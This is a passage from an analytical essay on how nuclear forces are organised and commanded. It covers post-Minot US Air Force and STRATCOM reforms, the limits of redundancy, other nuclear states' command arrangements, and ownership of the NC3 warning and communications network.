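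The independent review led by retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey (Department of Defense, 2014) found only a "loose federation of separate nuclear activities" five years after the merger. In the Air Force, at least ten kinds of nuclear work still involved at least twelve major organisations. Global Strike Command had brought more attention to the forces, but less than SAC once had. The Air Force considered the command too small for a four-star general, so the only four-star officer directly responsible for its nuclear forces was the chief of staff of the entire service. The reviewers wanted a four-star commander, and the command has since had several, including Bussiere.

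A supporter of unified control can fairly reply that the merger was incomplete. The Air Force had combined the operating units but left much of the buying, engineering and repair elsewhere. At least four separate offices still managed support for the nuclear bombers.

Yet many of the problems had little to do with the number of commands. Sailors at a Navy reactor training unit in Charleston had cheated too, and the reviewers thought the causes in the two services were remarkably similar. Both services used exams that could decide a career but poorly measured whether someone could do the job. Units reported being fully staffed when they were short of qualified people. One had 140% of its authorised apprentices but only 40% of its authorised experienced technicians. Hagel blamed a lack of focus and resources, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent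 with force improvement efforts*.

The Air Force had responded to the Minot flight by sharply increasing inspections, which created a new problem. In 2013, Minot's missile wing spent more than 100 days on inspections and similar activities. Three organisations could inspect a base at the same time, with a combined team of 90 people. Commanders began to care more about passing inspections than about the work itself. The Navy had some of the same trouble. Its missile maintenance unit at Bangor, Washington, recorded 100 outside inspections in a year. The internal review remains classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) reports that some corrective actions had made the original problems worse.

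These reviews were not fully independent of one another. Welch, a former head of SAC, had also led the Defense Science Board's inquiry into the Minot flight and the board's later follow-up work. He knew the subject well but may have been inclined to treat SAC as the standard. Outside reviews could also miss a great deal. PBS noted that reviewers had rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional" in 2013, not long before the cheating came to light.

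### STRATCOM gains missions and gives them up

While the Air Force was dividing and reuniting its nuclear forces, STRATCOM was taking on work that had little to do with them. The 2002 merger gave it space and computer network operations. In January 2003 the President added global strike, missile defence, information operations, global command and control, and oversight of intelligence and surveillance. STRATCOM also took on countering weapons of mass destruction in 2005. It was given these missions because several organisations had been handling most of the newer ones ad hoc, with no joint command in charge, according to *Military Transformation* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

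General James Cartwright, then head of STRATCOM, gave most of the daily work to functional components led by people who already ran related organisations. The director of the National Security Agency led network warfare, for example, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency led intelligence and surveillance. The headquarters kept nuclear command and control. Cartwright (2005), in *Strategic Forces and Nuclear Weapons Issues*, told senators that the arrangement would use existing expertise without adding layers of organisation.

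It did add to some people's work, however. Cartwright put the commander of Eighth Air Force, whose headquarters supervised the bomber bases, in charge of the component for space and global strike. By 2007 that headquarters had too few staff for all its duties.

GAO found that STRATCOM had made progress in setting up its new missions but had no measures for judging the results. Officers in the Army, Navy and Air Force components said they needed clearer guidance on what STRATCOM expected of them. The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendation for a system to measure results, saying it already had suitable measures. The Science Board's Minot inquiry, which gives a better idea of what happened to the nuclear mission, found nuclear work spread across 24 offices in STRATCOM's headquarters. The most senior officer who dealt with it every day held a rank equivalent to lieutenant colonel. Putting many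 missions under one commander had reduced the attention that nuclear forces received, the same harm that investigators attributed to divided responsibility in the Air Force.

In July 2017 General John Hyten, by then STRATCOM's commander, announced that he was consolidating 18 component commands into four, for air and missile forces, maritime forces, missile defence, and space, according to Defense Daily. STRATCOM then lost many of the responsibilities it had gained. The Congressional Research Service records that Cyber Command, part of STRATCOM since 2009, became a separate combatant command. The Trump administration made Space Command independent again in 2018, and a new command plan in 2022 transferred missile defence to it. However, STRATCOM's commander gained responsibility for the NC3 network in 2018. The command is now much closer to the nuclear organisation it was in 1992. That should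 help it concentrate, but the number of components is a poor guide to performance without the kind of measures GAO asked for.

### When a second organisation makes failure less likely

Divided control also has benefits. When the Air Force needed a better way to manage its nuclear equipment after 2007, both the Science Board and Schlesinger's task force recommended learning from the Navy's Strategic Systems Programs. If one service had run all the strategic forces, its decline could have affected every weapon, and investigators would have had no working alternative to recommend. It also helped that Donald, who investigated the Air Force's shipment to Taiwan, was a Navy officer with no stake in protecting the Air Force.

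Separate services can also back rival designs. The Navy built 41 missile submarines of the Polaris generation, far more than the Air Force had wanted. A single organisation that preferred bombers might well have bought fewer. Rivalry is expensive because the country may pay for both designs.

The argument for redundancy is that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. The political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to government in 1969, when most reformers regarded overlapping agencies as waste. If each crew misses a wrongly loaded weapon once in 100 cases, four crews checking independently will all miss it only once in 100 million.

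The result depends on the checks being independent. Let *c* be the chance of a shared error, a fault that makes every crew fail together. Let *p* be each crew's chance of missing the weapon otherwise, and *n* the number of crews. The chance that they all miss it is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

If *c* is one in 1,000 and *p* is one in 100, two crews will both miss the weapon about 1.1 times in 1,000, and four crews will all miss it about 1.0 times in 1,000. Doubling the number of crews helps very little because the shared error remains. These figures are illustrative, but the Minot crews did share an error. They all assumed from the start that the missiles were unarmed, so their four checks gave far less protection than the procedure seemed to provide.

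In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that redundancy can also make a system more dangerous in three ways. Extra parts make the system more complicated and can introduce new shared errors. People may take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. An organisation that feels safer may also take greater risks, which can offset the safety it has gained.

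His earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), includes an example from nuclear warning in which a backup created a new way for a false alarm to occur. In the 1960s SAC kept an armed B-52 near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar station went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, it would have silenced both the radar station and the bomber, and SAC might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

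Sagan's point about people taking less care fits the Minot flight, since each crew knew that others were responsible for checking the same missiles, though nobody can prove that this was the cause. His warning about added complexity fits the overlapping inspections of 2013, which took so much time that they interfered with the work they were meant to protect.

A crew at Barksdale finally found the warheads by examining the missiles instead of relying on Minot's paperwork. That crew belonged to the same major command as the crews that had failed. A separate chain of command can encourage this kind of checking, but two organisations that trust the same faulty record will still make the same mistake.

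## How other nuclear states divide control

American experience comes from one political system with a very large budget, and several other nuclear states have allocated the same powers differently. Russia coordinates three forces through a central military staff, and China does so through a commission of its ruling party. India created a single command in 2003, while Pakistan appointed the first head of a similar one only in July 2026. Britain avoids much of the problem of dividing control because one service has all its nuclear weapons.

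Far less evidence is available for these states than for the United States. Their governments publish laws, doctrines and short announcements, but seldom investigations like those that followed the Minot flight. Their arrangements are therefore much easier to describe than to evaluate.

### Russia's three forces and its General Staff

The Strategic Rocket Forces run Russia's land-based missiles, the Navy runs the missile submarines and the Air Force flies the bombers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that land-based missiles carry about 892 deployed strategic warheads and submarine missiles about 704, and that about 200 more are at bomber bases.

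The General Staff, the central headquarters of the armed forces, coordinates the three. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the President decides on nuclear use, and the defence ministry plans and carries out the military side of deterrence through the General Staff. Russia's expertise in nuclear planning lies mainly in the General Staff's Main Operational Directorate, according to CNA's *Russian Military Role in US Russian Arms Control* (2024).

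The General Staff also passes on the order to fire. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a 2001 book, traces the order from the President to the General Staff's central command post, and then to the missile launchers and to relay stations for submarines and bombers. The services still have a role in this route. The General Staff controls submarines on patrol through the Navy's Main Staff, according to Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) describes the rocket forces' own command post, in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow. If the normal links fail, a backup system called Perimeter can launch rockets that broadcast the order directly to the silos.

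A separate organisation, the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, has stored and handled Soviet and then Russian warheads since 1958, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). It hands a warhead over to the missile crew once the weapon is installed in a silo. But Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with them, so a Russian Air Force commander would presumably need the directorate's cooperation to arm an aircraft. In the United States, the Air Force stores its own bomber weapons, and at Minot its own crews were the only people checking them.

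Russia may also divide the authority to release weapons. Only the President, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have the briefcases that can authorise a launch. Kristensen and colleagues write that one of the other two must cosign an order from President Putin, and Ryabikhin reports that a code must arrive from at least two briefcases. Podvig thinks a Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone, but he knows of no reliable information about who must join the call at which the leaders decide. His caution seems right, since the published doctrine mentions only the President. Putin chooses the other two men, so a second signature might protect better against an impostor or a technical fault than against a bad decision.

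This system is vulnerable because an attack on Moscow could destroy both the leaders and the headquarters that transmits their orders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter and several reserve command posts for that reason. Perimeter's designers considered letting it order a launch automatically, but the leadership never adopted the idea.

There is little solid evidence of AI in Russian nuclear command. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that Perimeter's central software uses AI, but describes it as unconfirmed. A better-documented example is a 2015 proposal for an automated system to manage supplies for mobile missile units, which the Russian International Affairs Council cites in a discussion of AI in logistics. The service that maintains the missiles would use this system, which would have no part in deciding when to fire them.

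### Why Sergeyev's joint command failed

In the late 1990s Russia nearly adopted a joint command. Igor Sergeyev, the defence minister, had previously led the rocket forces and had just merged the military space forces into them. In October 1998 he announced that he would put the rocket forces and the nuclear parts of the Navy and Air Force under a single command, according to Sokov, in *The Nuclear Debate of Summer 2000*. The rocket forces would have formed its core. Their commander, a protégé of Sergeyev's, was to lead it, and President Boris Yeltsin had reportedly approved, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Command Structure of Russian Strategic Forces Reorganized?*

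WPS's *Disputes About Organization of the Joint Command of Strategic Deterrence Forces* (1999), a digest of the debate in the Russian press, includes Sergeyev's argument that without a better system of command Russia's missiles would be decorative, however many it had. It also quotes a retired general, Lev Volkov, who expected the joint command to make the forces cheaper to run but admitted that no reorganisation could make up for a lack of money.

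The opponents replied that the General Staff already did this job. Alexander Lebed, then a regional governor, warned that a second headquarters would duplicate its work at great expense during an economic crisis. Makhmut Gareev, who had run the General Staff's operations department, accepted that command might need to be more centralised, but he wanted the General Staff to exercise it and the services to keep developing and preparing their own nuclear forces.

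Gareev's version resembles the US arrangement since 1992, with the General Staff in STRATCOM's place. The case for Sergeyev's command was therefore weaker than the US Air Force's case in 1959. The Air Force could point to hundreds of timing conflicts between separately written plans, whereas Russia already had one planner. Sergeyev's supporters would have had to show that the General Staff was planning badly, and the arguments WPS collected contain little evidence of that.

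The plan also threatened nearly everyone outside the rocket forces. The General Staff would have lost much of its responsibility for nuclear planning, and the Navy and Air Force would have lost control of their nuclear weapons and probably the money that came with them. In February 1999 Yeltsin set up a commission to settle the matter and made Sergeyev chairman, so some Russian newspapers expected it to approve the plan automatically. But Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the General Staff, was deputy chairman, and the heads of the Navy and Air Force were members. Russia never created the joint command.

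In July 2000 Kvashnin proposed cutting the rocket forces' missile divisions from 19 to two and ending the forces' status as a separate service. Sokov regards the proposal as partly a response to Sergeyev's plan. Vladimir Putin, now President, was close to the head of the Navy and had attended his doctoral thesis defence. The Security Council's decision that August is classified, but press leaks suggest that it lowered the rocket forces' status and kept ten or eleven divisions. The government reversed much of this two years later, after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, but it did not restore the rocket forces' former status.

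Sokov thinks Sergeyev's command could have permanently given nuclear weapons too much weight in Russian policy. Schlesinger's task force wanted a strong nuclear commander in the US Air Force because the nuclear mission was losing out on money and people. An equally strong commander could be harmful in a country trying to rely less on nuclear weapons, as Russia was in 2000.

### China's commission and the support forces beneath it

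China has land-based missiles in its Rocket Force, missile submarines in its Navy and nuclear-capable bombers in its Air Force. All three services answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping controls the armed forces. China has not published a procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, and outsiders do not know how many members of the commission would have to agree.

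Such direct control depends heavily on whether the leader trusts the officers below him. In July 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the Navy and the Air Force. The government did not say publicly how this affected the force's readiness.

On 19 April 2024 Xi disbanded the Strategic Support Force, which since December 2015 had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare units and had taken over the networks connecting the services. Its space department became the Aerospace Force and its network department became the Cyberspace Force, both directly under the Central Military Commission (Dahm 2024, *A Disturbance in the Force*). A new Information Support Force took on supplying information to all the services (ASPI, *‘Four services and four arms’ lifts CCP control over information warfare*). The official announcement called these new forces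 "arms" and ranked them separately from the four services, which include the Rocket Force (translated in Mulvaney, *The PLA’s New Information Support Force*).

The change lets the commission's leaders deal with each force directly instead of through another headquarters, according to C4ISRNET's *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (2024). The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) offers a further explanation, that the old force was probably always a temporary home for units not yet ready to stand alone. On that reading, the units do much the same work as before but report to a higher level.

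China's 2024 military reorganisation affects who could control AI decision support. A program that helped the Rocket Force assess a possible attack would need satellite data, a network to carry it and protection against hackers. Three organisations now divide most of that work, and the Rocket Force commands none of them. If the satellite data were late or wrong, only the Central Military Commission would have authority over everyone involved. The former Strategic Support Force headquarters could have settled some of these problems at a lower level, although nobody outside China knows whether it did. No public source confirms that China uses an AI tool in nuclear command, so this analysis is an inference from the organisation chart.

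### India's single command

India's draft nuclear doctrine called for unity of command over the nuclear forces, including aircraft and missiles that can also carry conventional weapons (Arms Control Association, *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*). In January 2003 the government approved a Commander-in-Chief for a new Strategic Forces Command, who would "manage and administer all Strategic Forces" (Press Information Bureau, 2003).

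In American terms, that phrase seems to cover both operational and administrative control. According to The Diplomat's *The Evolution of India's Strategic Forces Command* (2025), the command handles, secures, stores and launches the weapons. That is a wider role than STRATCOM's. But the Air Force still has the aircraft and pilots, and the Navy still crews the missile submarines. The 2003 announcement did not list the units that moved to the new command, and public documents do not make clear who pays for their upkeep or who decides whether an aircraft is available for nuclear duty.

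India's armed services kept influence over its Strategic Forces Command. They take turns providing its commander, which avoids the American fear of 1959 that one service would always be in charge. When it began, the command reported to the chairman of the committee of service chiefs (Joseph, 2003, *India sets up Strategic Forces Command*). The three chiefs also sit on the Executive Council, which advises on nuclear decisions and carries them out, according to the Indian Defence Review.

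In India, the power to release nuclear weapons belongs to a separate Political Council, which the Prime Minister chairs. The draft doctrine had given this power to the Prime Minister personally. Consulting a council takes longer, but India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need to decide while an enemy's missiles are still in the air.

The Indian government has not said publicly who could authorise a nuclear launch if an attack killed the Political Council. The Nautilus Institute's *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* points out that the 2003 announcement made the council the only body able to authorise nuclear use and also mentioned "alternate chains of command" for retaliation. The government has reason to keep the successors secret, since an enemy could target them, but outsiders cannot tell whether an officer could ever order a launch without a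 politician.

India's aircraft probably pose the same problem as American B-52s. In a war with Pakistan, the Indian Air Force would want them for conventional missions just when the Strategic Forces Command might want to hold them back. Public sources do not show which of the two would get its way.

### Pakistan's new strategic commander

Until 2025 Pakistan divided its nuclear forces among separate Army, Navy and Air Force strategic commands and coordinated them centrally. The National Command Authority, a body of politicians and senior officers under the Prime Minister, oversaw the commands, with the Strategic Plans Division as its secretariat. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee was the senior officer for matters that concerned all three services.

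Pakistan's 27th Constitutional Amendment, passed in November 2025, abolished the post of Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee. It also made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces over all three services and created a Commander of the National Strategic Command. A National Assembly bill replaced the chairman's title with the new commander's in a chapter heading of the Army Act, but the jobs are different, since the chairman had coordinated the services as a whole.

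General Aamer Raza became the first commander of Pakistan's National Strategic Command on 24 July 2026, according to Geo News' *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command* (2026). The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026) describes the new body as one operational headquarters for the three strategic commands, meant to integrate planning and simplify command. The National Command Authority would still decide on nuclear use, and the Strategic Plans Division would remain its secretariat.

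However, observers disagree about who reports to Raza. Banerji (2026), in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, expects both the head of the Strategic Plans Division and the Army's strategic commander to report to him, but writes only that the air and navy chiefs would have to "interact" with him. Banerji once ran the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence service, so he knows the subject but is hardly neutral. If he is right, the Prime Minister's nuclear secretariat now reports to a general, and the Navy and Air Force may have kept more control than The Quint suggests. It is also unclear where the Army's new Rocket Force Command fits in.

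The rules for choosing the commander give the Army a large advantage. Under Article 243 of *The Constitution of Pakistan*, the Prime Minister must appoint an army officer, on the army chief's recommendation, so Navy and Air Force officers cannot lead the command even though their services contribute forces to it. The commander serves for three years. The army chief can recommend another three, and nobody can challenge the extension in court, according to The Express Tribune.

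This is roughly what the US Navy feared from Strategic Air Command and Russia's Navy feared from Sergeyev. Pakistan's other services had less chance of blocking the change because it was part of a constitutional amendment that put the army chief above them. In August 2026 parliament went further and gave the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all three services (Arab News, *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military*, 2026). Parliament amended the National Command Authority's founding act the same day. The law minister called the bills technical, but opposition members protested and walked out.

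The new system should at least reduce disputes between services about who gives orders. Its main risk is that one man now commands the armed forces, leads the Army and recommends the nuclear commander, so officers who advise the Prime Minister on nuclear use may all owe him their positions. It is too early to judge the command's performance.

### Britain, France and the six states compared

The Royal Navy has operated all of Britain's nuclear weapons since 1998, when the Royal Air Force gave up its last nuclear bombs. Four submarines carry Trident missiles, and only the Prime Minister can authorise their use. Each Prime Minister also writes sealed letters telling the submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Relying on one service avoids rivalry between nuclear forces but leaves Britain without a backup if the submarines develop a common fault. In June 2025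 the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, which would give the Royal Air Force a limited nuclear role again. The aircraft would carry American bombs, and the US President would have to authorise their use.

France divides its nuclear forces between two services. The Navy runs four missile submarines, and the Air and Space Force flies Rafale aircraft with nuclear cruise missiles, which the Navy can also launch from carrier aircraft. The President orders their use, and the chief of the defence staff prepares the plans and ensures the forces carry out the order. France keeps two kinds of force so that one can survive if the other fails. It has kept them under separate commanders, which is manageable with a few hundred warheads and one planning staff. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over nuclear decisions,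 but neither has said which organisation would run any AI tools that support them.

In the table, "owns" means mans and maintains, and the entries for planning in China and India are the least certain.

| | Who owns the forces | Who plans | Who directs them | Who releases the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Rocket forces, Navy and Air Force; a separate directorate stores warheads | General Staff | General Staff, through the services' headquarters | President, probably with a second official |
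| China | Rocket Force, Navy and Air Force | Central Military Commission and its staff | Central Military Commission | Central Military Commission; procedure unpublished |
| India | The services and the Strategic Forces Command; exact split unpublished | Probably the Strategic Forces Command | Strategic Forces Command | Political Council under the Prime Minister |
| Pakistan | Army, Navy and Air Force | Strategic Plans Division and the new command; split unclear | National Strategic Command | National Command Authority under the Prime Minister |
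| Britain | Royal Navy | Ministry of Defence | Royal Navy's operational headquarters | Prime Minister |
| France | Navy, and Air and Space Force | Chief of the defence staff | Chief of the defence staff, through two force commanders | President |

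## Assigning a shared system: the warning and communications network

A missile or a submarine belongs to one service, even when another organisation decides what it does, whereas the services, several commands and various Pentagon agencies each own parts of the NC3 network. STRATCOM's commander needs all those parts to work together. An AI tool that drew on several services' data to advise one commander would be in much the same position, so NC3 is the closest precedent for deciding who should control such a tool.

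Congress and the Pentagon have tried several times since 2013 to settle who is responsible for NC3. The most important attempt, in 2018, gave STRATCOM authority over how the network runs and what it needs, but left the services to buy the equipment.

### Who owns the network

It is hard to put someone in charge of NC3 without an agreed list of what is in it, and published counts differ. The usual estimate is 250 systems, but the official in charge of redesigning the network told SpaceNews (2019) that it consisted of more than 100 programmes. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, a summary of a GAO audit, reports that the Air Force alone had 62 component systems, about 70% of the military's total, which would make the total only about 90. Differing definitions probably explain some of the gap, since one programme can buy several systems.

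The Congressional Research Service and Cortino and Murphy describe the main sensors, satellites and aircraft:

| System | What it does | Who runs it | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS satellites | Detect the heat of missile launches | Space Force | Next-Generation OPIR satellites, with the first launch delayed to 2026 |
| Ground radars, including sites in Alaska and Greenland | Track missiles in flight | Space Force | Periodic upgrades |
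| AEHF satellites | Carry messages in a nuclear war | Space Force | Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites |
| E-4B aircraft | Serves as a flying command centre for the President and the Secretary of Defense | Air Force | E-4C, in the mid to late 2030s |
| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to submarines and can launch silo missiles | Navy | E-130J, for the submarine relay only |

A command centre in the Pentagon, separate from STRATCOM's in Nebraska, supports the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Some messages also travel over commercial infrastructure.

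Most of the satellites that carry nuclear communications or warn of missiles also support conventional operations, SpaceNews reported in 2018. A satellite designed only for STRATCOM would suit nuclear operations better, but the Space Force also has to serve regional commanders from the same budget.

The parts are also of little use without one another. The military launched the first AEHF satellite in 2010. A GAO audit found that development of the satellite terminals for bombers had slipped by several years, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine. In February 2024, General Cotton told Congress that all the satellites were in place but the military had not quite finished installing the terminals in its command posts. Divided ownership does not explain this delay very well, because the Department of the Air Force was responsible for both the satellites and the terminals.

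### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

A missile's engines give off intense heat while they burn, so infrared satellites can detect a launch within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines stop, the satellites have much less heat to detect. Ground radars then pick up the missile as it comes over the horizon and track its path to determine where it is going.

The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the satellite and radar data with reports from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Officers use it to judge whether an attack is under way against North America, American forces or allies. The system relies on a principle called dual phenomenology, which requires evidence of an attack to come from two independent sources that use different physical means of detection, such as infrared and radar.

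Infrared satellites and radars tend to make different errors. An infrared satellite might register a heat source on the ground as a launch, but no radar would then detect an object flying towards the United States. A faulty radar might show a missile that does not exist, but the satellites would have detected no launch. Two infrared satellites of the same design offer less protection against false alarms, since the same heat source could cause the same error in both.

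Requiring agreement also has a cost. Suppose each sensor has a chance *f* of raising a false alarm and a chance *m* of missing a real attack, and that their errors are independent. If a warning needs both sensors, the chances are:

- false warning: *f*²
- no confirmed warning of a real attack: 1 − (1 − *m*)², or roughly 2*m* when *m* is small

As an illustration, if *f* is one in 1,000 and *m* is one in 100, the rule cuts false warnings to one in a million but leaves about two real attacks in 100 unconfirmed. The United States has accepted this trade because a false warning could lead a President to start a nuclear war. However, the rule also gives an enemy a reason to attack the satellites, since blinding just one kind of sensor would prevent confirmation. US intelligence agencies say that Russia and China are developing weapons that could do this.

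The rule guards against only some kinds of shared error, because the sensors use different physics but depend on some of the same organisations and computers. The Space Force now operates both the satellites and the radars, so a mistake in how it trains people or updates software could affect both. The data also pass through one system that combines them, and a fault there could make it appear that two working sensors had detected something when neither had.

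### Looking for one manager, 1991 to 2017

The Air Force once had something close to a single manager for its nuclear communications. According to Burdette's *Conflicting Guidance* (2018), Air Force Communications Command had been taking over management of Strategic Air Command's most important links. In 1991 the Air Force turned the communications command into an agency. When Strategic Air Command broke up the next year, its communications equipment went with the bombers and missiles to different commands.

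In 2010, nine hours after someone replaced a circuit card in an underground launch control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, a series of malfunctions briefly interrupted communications between missile crews and their missiles. Unaffected control centres restored full control within the hour. A former head of Global Strike Command told Burdette that this was when the Air Force realised how big its NC3 problem was. But the incident is fairly weak evidence about ownership, because the trouble seems to have started with one piece of equipment and the backup centres worked.

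Congress took the first step in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2014, which created a Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System. The council let senior officials discuss the whole network but put none of them in charge of it. General Hyten, who led STRATCOM from 2016 to 2019, later described the structure he had inherited as "committee-like".

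In August 2015 the Air Force made Global Strike Command responsible for all the service's NC3 systems, which it now treated as a single weapon system, and ordered the command to set up an Air Force NC3 Center. Under the original plan, the command's communications director would run the centre and also have authority over the headquarters staff. The centre opened provisionally on that basis in October 2016. Six months later General Robin Rand, who led Global Strike Command, made it a separate organisation under its own colonel.

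The command never properly updated its instructions to match. Burdette compared the original order, two later Global Strike Command documents, Rand's own guidance and the centre's account of its role, and found that they all assigned responsibilities differently. In interviews, officials on the staff and in the centre gave conflicting accounts of their duties, and some had never read the original order. The two groups were also competing for posts. Burdette was an Air Force major writing a student thesis, but he had worked in missile control centres and at STRATCOM, and the contradictions are in the documents he compares. His evidence shows that people can remain unsure who is responsible even after an organisation appoints a single manager.

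A GAO audit published in August 2017 found that the Air Force had improved its oversight but concentrated on keeping existing systems going, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force's Nuclear Command, Control and Communications Face Challenges, GAO Says*. The service lacked the resources for long-term needs. Four of its eight NC3 purchasing programmes had compressed schedules that could lead to delays, as Martin reported in *GAO*. Two others planned to start development without engineering assessments of whether the designs were feasible and affordable.

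### What STRATCOM gained in 2018

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis visited STRATCOM in September 2017 and, by Hyten's account, spent about half a day there discussing NC3. Mattis was worried that the network had no coherent system of management, and he ordered a review. In 2018 he made STRATCOM's commander the single operational commander for NC3. The change divided the main powers as follows:

| Power | What it covers | Who holds it |
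|---|---|---|
| Operations | Running the network as a whole | STRATCOM |
| Requirements | Stating what the network must be able to do | STRATCOM |
| Systems engineering and integration | Designing the parts so that they work together | STRATCOM |
| Resources and acquisition | Overseeing budgets and purchases across the Pentagon | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Buying and upkeep | Signing contracts, training crews and maintaining equipment | Mainly the services |

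STRATCOM set up an NC3 Enterprise Center to use its new powers. It declared the centre ready for initial operations on 3 April 2019, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM announces initial operational capability of NC3 Enterprise Center*. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, its first director, had a small staff and relied on experts in the services and the Pentagon. She compared the centre's main task to drawing up a blueprint that shows where a house's pipes and wiring should go. The services would then buy what the plan called for.

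The weakness of this arrangement is that STRATCOM cannot make the services pay. If the Navy would rather spend its money on ships than on a new radio, STRATCOM's commander can object and appeal to the Secretary of Defense, but cannot buy the radio for the Navy. The services also have less reason to hurry than the commander who will depend on the equipment.

Even so, giving STRATCOM all the money would not have ended the division. NC3 equipment has to fit inside submarines, bombers and missile control centres that the services design and maintain. If STRATCOM bought a submarine's radio and the Navy bought the submarine, they would still have to agree on space, power and delivery dates. The services also have far more people who know how to buy equipment. The case for giving STRATCOM some buying power is stronger for the software and links that join the services' systems, since no service has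 a strong reason to pay for them.

In 2019 Durham-Ruiz said that the Pentagon's budget contained no consolidated line for NC3. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress created a "unified major force program" for NC3, a budget category that groups spending by mission across organisations. It also required a yearly assessment of the budget for maintaining and modernising the network. These figures make it easier for STRATCOM and Congress to see when a service is spending too little, although each service still controls its own share.

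The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. That averages $15.4 billion a year, about 26 times what Congress provided for STRATCOM's headquarters operations in fiscal year 2026. The estimate was double the office's 2019 figure of $77 billion over ten years. The increase is weak evidence that the reform failed to control costs, because the two estimates cover different decades and expected spending on nuclear forces as a whole nearly doubled too. NC3 made up about 16% of the total in both estimates.

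### One aircraft, two jobs and no agreed successor

The E-6B Mercury is a good test of the reform because it serves both the Navy and the Air Force. It relays messages to submarines, a mission the Navy calls TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". It also provides a backup way to launch Air Force missiles, as part of STRATCOM's airborne command post mission, known as Looking Glass.

The Air Force used to fly its own aircraft for Looking Glass. The Navy took over the mission in 1998, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Seeks Comments From Companies By Jan. 8 On Looking Glass-Next*. Using one fleet for both missions presumably saved money, but it left the Air Force's backup launch system dependent on the Navy's aircraft.

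Navy squadrons based in Oklahoma fly the E-6B, and a programme office manages its upgrades and maintenance, according to EIN Presswire's *Navy Accepts Upgraded E-6B Mercury, Delivering Enhanced Capabilities to the Fleet*. Air Force crews on board operate the launch equipment. On 5 November 2025, one of these crews launched an unarmed Minuteman missile from Vandenberg in California (Defense-Aerospace, *Congress Demands Answers on the Future of the Airborne Command Post*, 2025). So the two services can share the aircraft in daily operations without much difficulty.

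The services have had more trouble replacing the E-6B. The Navy chose the E-130J, a version of the C-130J-30 transport aircraft, and expects it to start taking over in the late 2020s. General Cotton said the new aircraft would carry out the "TACAMO mission only". The choice makes sense for the Navy, which needs to reach its submarines and has no silo missiles to launch, but it leaves the Air Force without an aircraft for Looking Glass once the E-6B retires.

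The Air Force still has some time because the Navy is upgrading the E-6B to fly until fiscal year 2038. The Air Force is replacing the launch equipment on board with a version that will also work with its new Sentinel missile, which it plans to field in 2033, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel*. If both dates hold, the E-6B will serve as a backup for Sentinel for only about five years. The Navy would also have to keep enough E-6Bs flying for a mission that mainly benefits the Air Force.

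STRATCOM has been responsible for NC3 requirements since 2018, but in December 2025 the Air Force still had not announced a replacement aircraft. Cotton had said earlier that year that a study of the options was under way. The Air Force has since opened a programme called Looking Glass-Next and asked companies for comments.

In the meantime, Congress passed a provision to press the Air Force for a plan to buy the new command post. Section 154 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 withholds 20% of the travel budget of the Air Force Secretary's office until the Secretary consults STRATCOM's commander and submits the plan. In it, the Secretary must consider whether expanding C-130J-30 production could provide the aircraft, and explain how Looking Glass will relate to a separate Air Force project for launching missiles from the air.

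The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further and withhold 40% until the same report arrives, according to the text published by Bill Sponsor. The bill is not law, but its wording implies that the senators who drafted it were still waiting for the report. STRATCOM needs the aircraft and has the right to be consulted, but Congress has the real leverage because it is threatening to withhold the Air Force's money.

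Having two kinds of aircraft may still turn out well. A fault that grounded every E-6B today would interrupt both the submarine relay and the backup launch system, and separate fleets would reduce that risk. Using the C-130J-30 for both missions would lose some of this benefit, though it might be cheaper. The Navy's decision to split the missions is therefore easier to defend than the lack of an agreed plan for Looking Glass at the time.

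### How well the reform has worked

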